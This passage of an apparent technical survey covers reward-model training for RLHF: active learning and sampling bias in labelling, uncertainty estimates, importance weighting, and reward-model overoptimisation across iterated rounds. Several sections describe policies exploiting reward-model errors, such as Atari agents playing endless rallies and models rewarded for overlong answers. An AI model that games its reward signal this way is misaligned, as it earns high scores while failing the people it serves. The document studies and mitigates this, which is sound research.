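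| Counting a case twice | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Dividing by zero | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A selector retrained after each round moves down the list and covers all three mistakes in three rounds. A frozen selector uses the first column every time, so it keeps picking dropped minus signs after the reward model has learned to catch them. If the policy also stopped dropping minus signs, the frozen scores would be wrong for a second reason.

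Retraining the selector also makes progress harder to measure, because each round then collects solutions that the latest reward model wrongly rates highly. The model will therefore do badly on every new batch, even if it is improving steadily on ordinary solutions. A team needs a separate random sample of solutions to measure that improvement.

A retrained selector also learns from a sample it helped to choose. Suppose 80% of neatly laid-out solutions are correct, so the reward model learns to score neat solutions highly. If the next batch consists of neat solutions and 80% of them are wrong, a model trained on that batch could learn that neatness is a sign of error. It would then give untidy solutions the highest scores, and could learn the reverse from the following batch. Training on all earlier labels should reduce these swings, as it does in DAgger, and so should labelling individual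 steps. It is unknown whether anything like this caused the instability that Lightman and colleagues saw.

### A group that the learner never checks

The general problem is sampling bias, where the labelled items no longer resemble the items on which the model will be used. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example in which unlimited labels do not help. The data lie in four groups along a line, and the learner must choose a cutoff that classifies everything to its left as negative and everything to its right as positive.

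| Group, from left to right | Share of data | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | Negative |
| Second | 5% | Positive |
| Third | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive |
| Fourth | 45% | Positive |

The learner starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly gets a label for the point closest to its current cutoff. With ten random labels, there is a 60% chance that none come from the second group. If all ten come from the two large groups, the first cutoff falls in the third group, and so does every point labelled after that. The learner finds the best cutoff within the third group but gets the whole second group wrong, an error of 5%. A cutoff between the first and second groups would have an error of 2.5%.

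In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta explains that one remedy is to keep every cutoff that is still plausible. At the start, these include all the cutoffs between the two large groups. Different cutoffs give the second group different labels, so the learner asks about that group.

Another remedy is to choose items at random with known probabilities and weight the results. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, request the label of item $t$ with probability $p_t$ and, if they get it, give it a weight of $1/p_t$. Items without a label get a weight of 0. To estimate a model's loss, they multiply its loss $\ell_t$ on each item by the item's weight $w_t$ and average over all $T$ items:

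$$\widehat{L} = \frac{w_1\ell_1 + w_2\ell_2 + \dots + w_T\ell_T}{T}$$ Suppose 1,000 points arrive in the proportions above, and the learner labels all 50 in the third group but only 10% of the others. It gets about five labels from the second group, each with a weight of 10, so they count as 50 points. On average, the learner now estimates the errors of the two cutoffs correctly, at 5% and 2.5%.

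The same principle repairs the policing urn. It works because the learner sets the selection probabilities and so, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out, knows exactly how biased its selection is. But the weights add noise. Even if every item has at least a 10% chance of selection, the basic guarantee by Beygelzimer and colleagues allows for up to 200 times as many labels as ordinary learning needs. Weighting also cannot recover items that have no chance of selection. PRM800K has this problem because the labellers received only the top-scoring wrong answers, apart from a few correct solutions. In the smaller experiment, even the other 20% of solutions were the most convincing ones left, not a random sample.

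### When correcting the bias makes a model worse

A team can give every item some chance by picking at random a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time and taking the top-scoring item otherwise. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive the weights for a fixed pool from which each item can be taken only once. The $m$th of $M$ labels from a pool of $N$ items gets the weight

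$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the team picked that item. If all the remaining items were equally likely, the weight is 1.

With 1,000 items, 100 labels and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a top-scoring item picked first gets a weight of 0.10, and any other item picked first gets 9.1. Over the campaign, the ten or so random labels carry about 95% of the total weight. The correction removes the bias but almost discards the labels the selector chose. A selector that spreads its probabilities more evenly would avoid such extreme weights.

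Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting improved linear regression. With neural networks that classified images, it removed the bias in the estimated loss, but the resulting models were no better or slightly worse. They attribute this to two errors that partly cancelled. A flexible model fits its training data too well, so its loss there looks too low, while selecting hard examples makes the loss look too high. Weighting removes only the second error, which had been offsetting part of the first.

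These networks were tiny compared with language models, so the result is only suggestive for reward models. The researchers do recommend the weights for testing a finished model, where overfitting to the training data is no longer an issue. A team could therefore train its reward model on the chosen labels without weights, then use weights or a random sample to measure its accuracy.

All these corrections also assume a fixed source of items. If the policy changes, the correct weight is the selection weight times the importance weight for the new policy. For example, a solution picked with probability 0.1 has a selection weight of 10. If the new policy produces it half as often as the old one, its weight should be 5.

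### Labelling only the uncertain solutions

Later work on PRMs has mostly replaced human labellers with strong language models, which are cheaper but still costly on a large scale. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, present ActPRM, which asks for a label only when the reward model is uncertain. Its reward model has one shared network and an ensemble of small output layers, or heads. For each step $i$, let $\mu_i$ be the heads' average probability that the step is correct and $\sigma_i$ their standard deviation. ActPRM requests labels for a solution if any step, up to and including the first one it predicts to be wrong, satisfies

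$$\max(\mu_i,\,1-\mu_i) < 0.95 \quad\text{or}\quad \sigma_i > 0.005$$

If all the heads give a step 80%, the first test triggers a label request. If they average 97% with a standard deviation of 0.02, the second test triggers one. ActPRM skips a solution if every step has an average of 98% and a standard deviation of 0.002. BALD would not select the first case, because the heads agree, but Duan and colleagues found that using both tests worked better than using either alone.

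ActPRM never selects a mistake for labelling if all the heads are confident about it. OpenAI's rule targeted those mistakes, but it required an answer key, and ActPRM can be used without one.

In the first experiment, the reward model scored 100,000 solutions in batches and was updated on each batch's labels before scoring the next, so the scores were never more than one batch out of date. With half the labels, ActPRM scored 0.673 out of 1 for finding the first wrong step, matching a model trained on all of them. With 62.5% of the labels, it scored 0.680. The researchers chose the thresholds by trying 12 combinations on the same benchmark, which may have inflated the result, but most of the other combinations also beat random selection.

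In the second experiment, the model from the first selected 563,030 of 1,061,763 solutions in a single pass, which reduced the labelling by 47%. The reward model trained on these scored 0.750, compared with 0.735 for an earlier model of the same size whose labels had cost far more. In a separate test, 256,000 selected solutions also gave better results than 256,000 random ones. The selector was not updated this time, so some of the later labels may have covered errors that the earlier ones had already fixed.

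Two fixed language models wrote all these solutions. The experiments are good evidence that using uncertainty to choose what to label can reduce the number of labels needed when the models writing the solutions don't change. Duan and colleagues leave testing this on a policy in training to future work.

### Which uncertainty estimate to use

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that when a learner only needs to know which of two answers is better, it should consider where the confidence interval for their difference in reward lies, as well as how wide it is. Suppose the interval for one pair runs from 1 to 5. The first answer is better throughout that range, so another label would not change which answer is chosen. If the interval for another pair runs from −0.5 to 0.7, it is much narrower, but the better answer is still unknown. Their methods choose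 the second pair, and in tests they needed fewer labels than existing methods. However, the theory assumes a fixed set of answer pairs, and a policy in training keeps replacing them.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four common ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty:

- an ensemble of small heads on a shared network;
- an ensemble of lightweight adapters that modify the whole network;
- repeated predictions with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off;
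- a single linear head with a formula for its uncertainty.

The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a fixed set of comparisons. Their main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. No method was best in every case. The size of the underlying model and whether it had already been trained as a reward model mattered more than the choice of method.

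The spread of scores across an ensemble of reward models can also overstate uncertainty. Only score differences matter in the Bradley–Terry formula, so one head may score two answers 2 and 1 while another scores them 12 and 11. These heads agree completely about the preference, even though their scores are far apart. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps each head's scores centred on zero.

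By design, the study did not train a policy against the reward models. Its ranking may not hold for a policy that has shifted to kinds of answers that are not in RewardBench.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) did use uncertainty while a policy was changing. Its reward model compares two answers directly, which avoids the problem of arbitrary score levels. The model's uncertainty grows with a comparison's distance from the training data. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the comparison goes to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and generally more accurate language model, whose judgment replaces the reward model's.

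On RewardBench, the reward model alone was right 87.3% of the time and the judge alone was right 92.3% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of comparisons to the judge gave 91.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% when the same number of comparisons were chosen at random.

The researchers then trained a policy on about 20,000 prompts. It wrote four answers to each, and the system compared them in pairs. These are the finished policies' win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended questions:

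| Share of comparisons sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| 6–7% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

Choosing by uncertainty was better each time, but the gains were small. Two of the policies with random referrals did worse than the one with no referrals, even though the judge is more accurate overall. Differences of about a point could therefore be noise. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, random referrals did slightly better at the lowest rate.

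The experiment tested the trained policies but not whether the uncertainty estimates stayed accurate as the policy changed. A distance-based score has an advantage here because it should rate unfamiliar answers as uncertain. With a fixed threshold, though, more and more comparisons could go to the judge if the policy keeps moving away from the training data.

The reward model and its uncertainty estimates also stayed frozen throughout. If the policy adopts a new style of answer, the judge may evaluate thousands of examples, but the reward model isn't trained on any of them, so the next example looks just as uncertain. Xu and colleagues describe feeding the judge's decisions back into the reward model as a natural extension, and Google DeepMind has tested such a system, which updates its uncertainty heads with every batch.

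## Reward models that fall behind the policy they train

Training a policy against a reward model changes the policy, so the reward model has to score outputs unlike those it learned from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave early evidence that this is a problem. It trained agents to play Atari games using comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. In one test, a program with access to the game score supplied the labels, either throughout training or only at the start. Agents with only early labels did poorly. On Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

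In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues therefore collected labels throughout training, at a falling rate. The number of labels per step roughly halved each time the length of training doubled, so they collected about as many labels between steps 1 million and 2 million as between steps 2 million and 4 million. This gave the agent a reasonable reward model early on and left some labels for situations the agent reached later.

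Language model developers later made it routine to collect labels repeatedly. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic and Meta typically gave crowdworkers a newly trained policy every week and collected preference labels on its answers. For Llama 2, Meta started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's reward models were least reliable at high scores. The researchers attributed this to a lack of data there. A policy trained to earn high scores produces the kind of answers that the data lacked. So in each round, Anthropic collected comparisons of these answers, added them to the existing comparisons, and trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning also made the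 answers less varied, so the researchers deployed several versions of the policy at once.

One experiment compared policies trained with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset held answers mostly from an early model. The other was an equal mix of those answers, answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and answers from trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. Because the datasets were the same size and the training settings were identical, the improvement came from which answers people had compared.

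Besides collecting fresh labels, developers have to ask labelers the right question. Some of Anthropic's earlier policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. On sensitive topics, crowdworkers had been picking the more harmful of two answers, so the policies could learn from the data what to avoid but not what a good answer looked like. More labels of that kind would not have supplied the missing information, and the researchers planned to ask for the best answer instead.

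### How overoptimisation grows with distance

Overoptimisation occurs when the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its quality, as judged by humans, stalls or falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised policies against those models and tracked the gold reward.

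Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The gold reward gained followed two simple curves, one for best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ the strength of overoptimisation, and each method has its own values. With invented values of 0.6 and 0.2 for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at 1.48 when the KL divergence is about 55, then falls to 0.99 at a divergence of 200 and to zero at about 400. Whatever the coefficients, a curve of this form reaches zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak.

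Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar outputs. A reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More labels also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve gold reward, but training on four times as many new comparisons improved it substantially.

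They also derived what periodic retraining should achieve. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the final gold reward rises by

$$\beta d \log k$$

At a total divergence of 200 in the invented example, a second round would add 1.96, a third 1.15 and a fourth 0.81. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

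Under the same assumptions, the total is highest when every round covers the same distance. In their runs without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so by the formula, rounds should be evenly spaced in training steps. Christiano and colleagues instead collected more labels early. The formula leaves out their main reason for doing so, because it assumes the first reward model is as good as later ones.

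### More labels from the same policy

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model, in methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) that train the policy on preference labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with quality measured as win rate judged by GPT-4.

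Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much a larger set of labels helps. In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the improvement $\Delta$ over the starting policy is at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

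where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because the labels can at best identify the top answer among those compared, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. If $p$ is 0.01, the limit from the labels is 3.3 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5 with a million.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. A fit to $\log M$ was almost as good, at 0.990, so the exact form remains uncertain. A fit to $\sqrt{M}$ was far worse, at 0.803.

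They conclude that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, so ten times as many labels would support about 2.3 more units of divergence. Their experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of stored answers, without training a policy. These numbers don't carry over to reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found uses much more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement.

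All the compared answers came from the unchanged starting policy, and the theory requires pairs to be chosen without using what earlier labels revealed. The result therefore shows that a team gains little by labelling more of the same policy's answers, but it doesn't limit how much labels on an improved policy's answers could add.

### Why unlimited old labels may not be enough

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a reward model fitted to the first policy's outputs can stay wrong for later policies however many of those outputs people label. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters with the lowest expected loss on outputs from the first policy, $\pi^1$, and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest expected loss on outputs from the current policy, $\pi^i$. By definition,

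$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

More labels from the first policy bring the fitted reward model's parameters closer to $\theta^\circ$, but the right parameters for the current policy are $\theta^*$. These generally differ if no parameter setting reproduces human judgement exactly.

Suppose the true quality of an answer $x$ hundred words long is $4x - x^2$, which rises up to 200 words and then falls. The reward model can represent only straight lines, and the first policy's answers are evenly spread between 0 and 100 words. The line that best fits the true quality over this range rises by 3 points per hundred words, and more labels on such answers would not change it. Training the policy against this reward model makes its answers longer. Between 200 and 300 words, the best-fitting line falls by 1 point per hundred words, but the reward model still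 adds 3 points for each extra hundred words.

A reward model that could represent the true curve would not have this problem, because enough labels on short answers would determine the curve at every length. Real reward models are much more flexible than a straight line. The argument therefore proves only that a gap can exist, and measuring its size requires experiments.

### Reweighting old comparisons

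The remedy that Ackermann and colleagues propose is importance weighting, applied to the reward model's training data. A comparison of a preferred answer $y_w$ with a rejected answer $y_l$ to prompt $x$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi^i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l \mid x)}$$

The probability that a person prefers one given answer to another doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so it cancels out of the importance weights. Calculating the weights still requires the first policy's probability for every answer, which a team that bought its comparisons or took them from a public dataset may not have.

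Reweighting adds noise, and it adds more to comparisons than to single verdicts because a comparison's weight is the product of two ratios, one for each answer. In the company's earlier example, where worked explanations went from 20% to 70% of the answers, reweighting made 300 single verdicts worth about 117. If the experts had instead compared 300 pairs of independently drawn answers, those comparisons would be worth only about 46 after reweighting. A pair of worked explanations would have a weight of 12.25, and a pair of short replies would have a weight of 0.14.

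Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the weighted reward model becomes as good on the current policy's outputs as its design allows. Their bound on the remaining error is proportional to the largest weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight is 12.25, achieving the same bound therefore requires about 150 times as many comparisons as if it were 1.

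For language models, the ratios also multiply over every token. If all 212 tokens in a pair of 106-token answers became 5% more likely, the weight would be about 31,000. To avoid such extremes, Ackermann and colleagues used a much flatter version:

$$w_{\text{flat}} = \left(\frac{P_i}{0.9\,P_1 + 0.1\,P_i}\right)^{0.001}$$

$P_1$ and $P_i$ are the probabilities of the pair under the first and current policies. The fraction cannot exceed 10, so the weight cannot exceed 1.003. Even if all 212 tokens became 40% less likely, the pair would still have a weight of 0.90. The reward model therefore retrains on nearly the same data as before, and the proof does not cover weights this flat.

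### Results on summaries and chat

In the experiments, a gold model of 8 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers from the starting policy. Ackermann and colleagues then trained the policy in stages of 100,000 samples. Before each new stage, they retrained the reward model with new weights and set the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the first one. The table gives the share of answers that the gold model preferred to reference answers:

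| Task and policy | Before training | DPO | Standard reinforcement learning | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
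| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The full method won every time, by much more on summaries than on chat. The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results in place of the gold model, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

The weights may explain only a small part of this. In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard training reached a win rate of 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. Changing the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. The remaining 4 points are not much larger than the variation between runs. Four settings of the exponent, from 0.001 to 0.03, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend.

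The KL penalty test also suggests that the old reward model was not yet far out of date. If it had been, letting the policy move further from the labelled answers should have lowered the gold reward. Ackermann and colleagues point out that ProRL, a training method published the same year, resets the reference policy in the same way.

### Four rounds of fresh labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining with new labels. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold model of 7 billion parameters picked the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, and optimised a policy of 410 million parameters against it for 6,000 steps. They varied three decisions:

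| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels to use | The latest round, a sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Which reward model to use | The latest, an average or minimum of all scores, or one with averaged parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
| Where to start the policy | The latest policy, a blend, or the original policy | The original policy was the most reliable |

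Each configuration had 8 random seeds, except the one with only the latest labels, the latest reward model and a restarted policy, which had 4.

In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold reward of policies that restarted from the original stayed above zero with all three ways of choosing labels. Pooling helped most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200.

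Much of that advantage probably came from the amount of data. By the fourth round, the pooled set held 4,000 comparisons, while the other two held 1,000 each. Training on 1,000 comparisons sampled from all four rounds worked only slightly better than training on the latest 1,000. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, although their models and prompts were different.

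The experiment also gives evidence of another reason fresh labels help. When only the latest labels were used, the first-round and fourth-round reward models each trained on 1,000 comparisons and the policy started from the same point, but the fourth round went much better. Its labels were for answers from an already optimised policy, so they covered the kinds of answers the restarted policy was about to produce. Wolf and colleagues did not test the remaining alternative, 4,000 labels on the original policy's answers. Anthropic's comparison of two equal-sized datasets is more direct evidence that fresh labels help.

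As in DAgger, pooling old labels is safe here because the standards behind them never change.

Most methods improved little after the third round. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts shrinking gains, but it assumes that each round continues from the last, so it does not apply directly to policies that restart. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of reward-model and gold-model scores. The distributions differed again at high divergence in every round, so even a retrained reward model matched the gold model only over a limited range.

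### Why an overoptimised policy is hard to repair

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, restarting the policy worked better than continuing from the latest version, even though restarting throws away earlier training. With labels sampled the same way, policies that restarted improved in every round. Policies that continued became overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

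One cause is that a policy's answers become less varied as it trains. If it gives almost the same answer every time, a better reward model has few alternatives to reward, and the new labels compare answers that are nearly alike.

A compromise is to start each round from a blend of the latest policy's parameters and those it had at the start of the previous round. Blended policies improved steadily on average, particularly with the larger reward model, but the most badly overoptimised runs did not recover. A team that wants to continue from its latest policy should therefore stop each round before the gold reward falls. Overoptimisation in one round does less harm if the team restarts instead, but each new policy can then improve only as much as one round of training allows.

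### Small changes in reward, large changes in policy

As in the credit example, repeated retraining is sure to settle on a stable model if a small change in the model changes the data only slightly and certain other conditions hold. Wolf and colleagues argue that reward models generally don't meet the first condition, because a small change in reward can greatly change the policy optimised for it.

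Suppose the original policy is equally likely to give answers A and B, and the reward model scores them 1.001 and 1.000. With no KL penalty, the best policy always gives A. If retraining lowers A's score by 0.002, the best policy always gives B. The next batch then contains no comparisons involving A, although the reward model has hardly changed.

A KL penalty makes the change smoother. With a penalty of strength $\tau$, the best policy gives A with probability

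$$\pi(A) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\tau}\right)$$

Near a tie, a small change in the score difference changes this probability by $1/(4\tau)$ times as much. That factor is 0.25 when the penalty strength $\tau$ is 1, and 2,500 when $\tau$ is 0.0001, the value Wolf and colleagues used. A drop of 0.002 in A's score would change the probability by 0.0005 under the stronger penalty, but under the weaker one it would move the policy from almost always choosing A to almost always choosing B.

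In practice, the policy takes a limited number of small training steps and may never reach the optimum, so it reacts less sharply than this. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. In the experiments, the average results levelled off over the four rounds without oscillating. Without the guarantee, a team can't assume that another round will help, so it has to check each new round against fresh labels.

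### The cost of each remedy

The three main remedies require different resources:

| Remedy | New labels | Extra computing | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect labels on the latest policy's outputs | 1,000 per round in Wolf and colleagues' experiments | About 9 hours per round on one processor, for very small models | People's time |
| Reweight old labels | None | 19% more than standard training in Ackermann and colleagues' test | Old data may contain too few relevant outputs |
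| Tighten the KL limit | None | None | The policy improves less |

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 labels at about $36 and the computing for an Atari run at about $25. Their contractors needed only three to five seconds per comparison. But if an expert at the company needs five minutes to compare two technical answers, 300 comparisons take 25 hours.

Tightening the KL limit takes fewer resources than any other protection, but it does not make the reward model more accurate. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty had a similar effect to stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A limit is therefore most useful for keeping the policy near the labelled outputs until new labels arrive.

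The company could decide between reweighting and new labels by calculating the effective sample size. If 300 old comparisons have an effective sample size of 250 after reweighting, the current policy's answers resemble the labelled ones and the company can put off collecting new labels. If the effective sample size is only 46, most of the information about the current answers comes from a few pairs. The calculation has to use the full weights, because the flattened ones would make any old dataset look nearly as informative as a new one.

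A more direct test is to measure the reward model's accuracy on a random sample of current comparisons. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between answers from the early models, 70% between answers that a reward model had picked, and 67% between answers from trained policies. With 300 labels, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 2.7 percentage points, so one week's labels could reveal a drop of 7 points. But that reward model had trained on all three kinds of answers, and Anthropic attributed the drop to better answers being harder to tell apart. If two experts labelled the same pairs, their rate of agreement would show how much of a drop comes from harder comparisons.

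## When the policy steers the reward model's next version

In the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, retraining the reward model on the latest policy's outputs generally reduced overoptimisation. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) describe simulations in which it does not. New labels correct some of the reward model's errors, but the policy moves on to others, and the policy's true quality stays low. They call this alignment collapse and attribute it to ordinary training, which treats the reward model as fixed even though the policy's outputs determine what the next reward model learns.

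### Two parts of the gradient

The policy, with parameters $\theta$, moves first. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, is then refitted to the policy's outputs. Let $J(\theta,\phi)$ be the policy's expected score minus its KL penalty, $L(\theta,\phi)$ the reward model's loss on those outputs, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the parameters that minimise this loss. The policy's full objective is $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$. Because $\theta$ appears in it twice, the chain rule gives two terms:

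$$\nabla_\theta F = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{usual policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J}_{\text{steering term}}$$

The first term is the effect of changing the policy while the reward model stays the same. The steering term is the effect of the same change through the next version of the reward model, and standard methods leave it out.

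To find $d\phi^*/d\theta$, note that the slope $\nabla_\phi L$ is zero at the best fit and must stay zero as $\theta$ changes. With $H$ for the curvature $\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L$, this means

$$H\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} + \nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -H^{-1}\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L$$

The earlier example of answer length shows how much the steering term can matter. The true quality of an answer $x$ hundred words long is $4x - x^2$, which is highest at 200 words. Suppose the reward model scores answers as $\phi x$, where $\phi$ is the only number it can learn, and a penalty of $x^2/8$ discourages long answers. If all the policy's answers have length $x$, refitting gives $\phi = 4 - x$. The usual gradient is $\phi - x/4$, and the steering term is $-x$ because each extra hundred words lowers $\phi$ by 1.

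At 320 words, $\phi$ is 0.8 and the usual gradient is zero, so standard training stops there. The steering term is −3.2, so shorter answers would lead to a better score after refitting. With both terms, the policy stops at 178 words, where the true quality is 3.95, compared with 2.56 at 320 words. More labels at 320 words would not help, since the reward model already scores those answers correctly. As with the lender's stable loan size, data from the current policy contain no sign that another policy would do better.

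### Influence functions and the effective reward

The steering term can also be calculated output by output, using influence functions from robust statistics. An influence function gives the shift in a fitted model's parameters when one training example receives slightly more weight:

$$\mathcal{I}(x,y) = -H^{-1}\nabla_\phi \ell(x,y;\phi^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on output $y$ to prompt $x$. Its gradient shows which way the label pulls the parameters, and $H$ measures how firmly the rest of the data hold them in place. Gauthier and colleagues prove that a policy following the full gradient is in effect trained on the reward

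$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\, \mathcal{I}(x,y)\big\rangle$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the score over the policy's outputs. An output earns its own score plus a bonus if its label will move the reward model in a direction that raises the policy's scores generally.

They argue that this makes an optimal policy self-correcting, because it avoids outputs that the reward model overrates. But they note that outputs that cause the reward model to overrate them earn a positive bonus. The formula alone does not determine which effect is larger.

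The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which gives the model a single best fit. That assumption was false in the paper's neural-network simulation, where the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at all 81 checkpoints examined.

### Correcting overrated and underrated outputs

Inverting $H$ is impractical for a large model. Gauthier and colleagues therefore replace $H$ with the identity matrix and $\bar g$ with the gradient of the output's own score. They call the resulting method foresighted policy optimisation. With the squared-error loss $\frac12(r-U)^2$, where $U$ is the output's true value, the correction is

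$$-(r-U)\,\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$$

and the policy receives it with a weight $\gamma$. An overrated output loses reward and an underrated one gains. The adjustment is larger when the score is more sensitive to the reward model's parameters.

In the length example, $\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$ is $x^2$. With $\phi = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, two answers near the stopping point of 320 words would be scored as follows:

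| Length | Score $r$ | True value $U$ | $-(r-U)\|\nabla r\|^2$ | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 words (overrated) | 2.64 | 2.31 | −3.59 | 2.28 |
| 310 words (underrated) | 2.48 | 2.79 | +2.98 | 2.78 |

The uncorrected scores favour the longer answer and the corrected ones favour the shorter. Rearranging the formula shows why it works so well:

$$r - \gamma(r-U)\|\nabla r\|^2 = \big(1-\gamma\|\nabla r\|^2\big)\,r + \gamma\|\nabla r\|^2\,U$$

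The corrected score is a weighted average of the reward model's score and the true value. For the 310-word answer, the true value has 96% of the weight. A policy trained on this score needs little foresight, because it is trained mostly on the true value.

### Using successive reward models instead of the true value

No team knows $U$ for every output, or it would not need a reward model. The second version of the method estimates the error from the way scores change. If the reward model takes one gradient step on an output's label, with learning rate $\eta$, the output's score changes by approximately

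$$r_{\phi_{t+1}} - r_{\phi_t} \approx -\eta\,(r_{\phi_t}-U)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_{\phi_t}\|^2$$

This is the correction multiplied by $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the score of the 330-word answer would fall by 0.036. The policy can therefore use the difference between the last two reward models, $r_{\phi_t} - r_{\phi_{t-1}}$, as its correction.

In practice, the latest labels are for other outputs, so the method assumes that errors on new outputs resemble those just corrected. If no recent label covers a kind of error, that error doesn't change the score and the method doesn't correct it.

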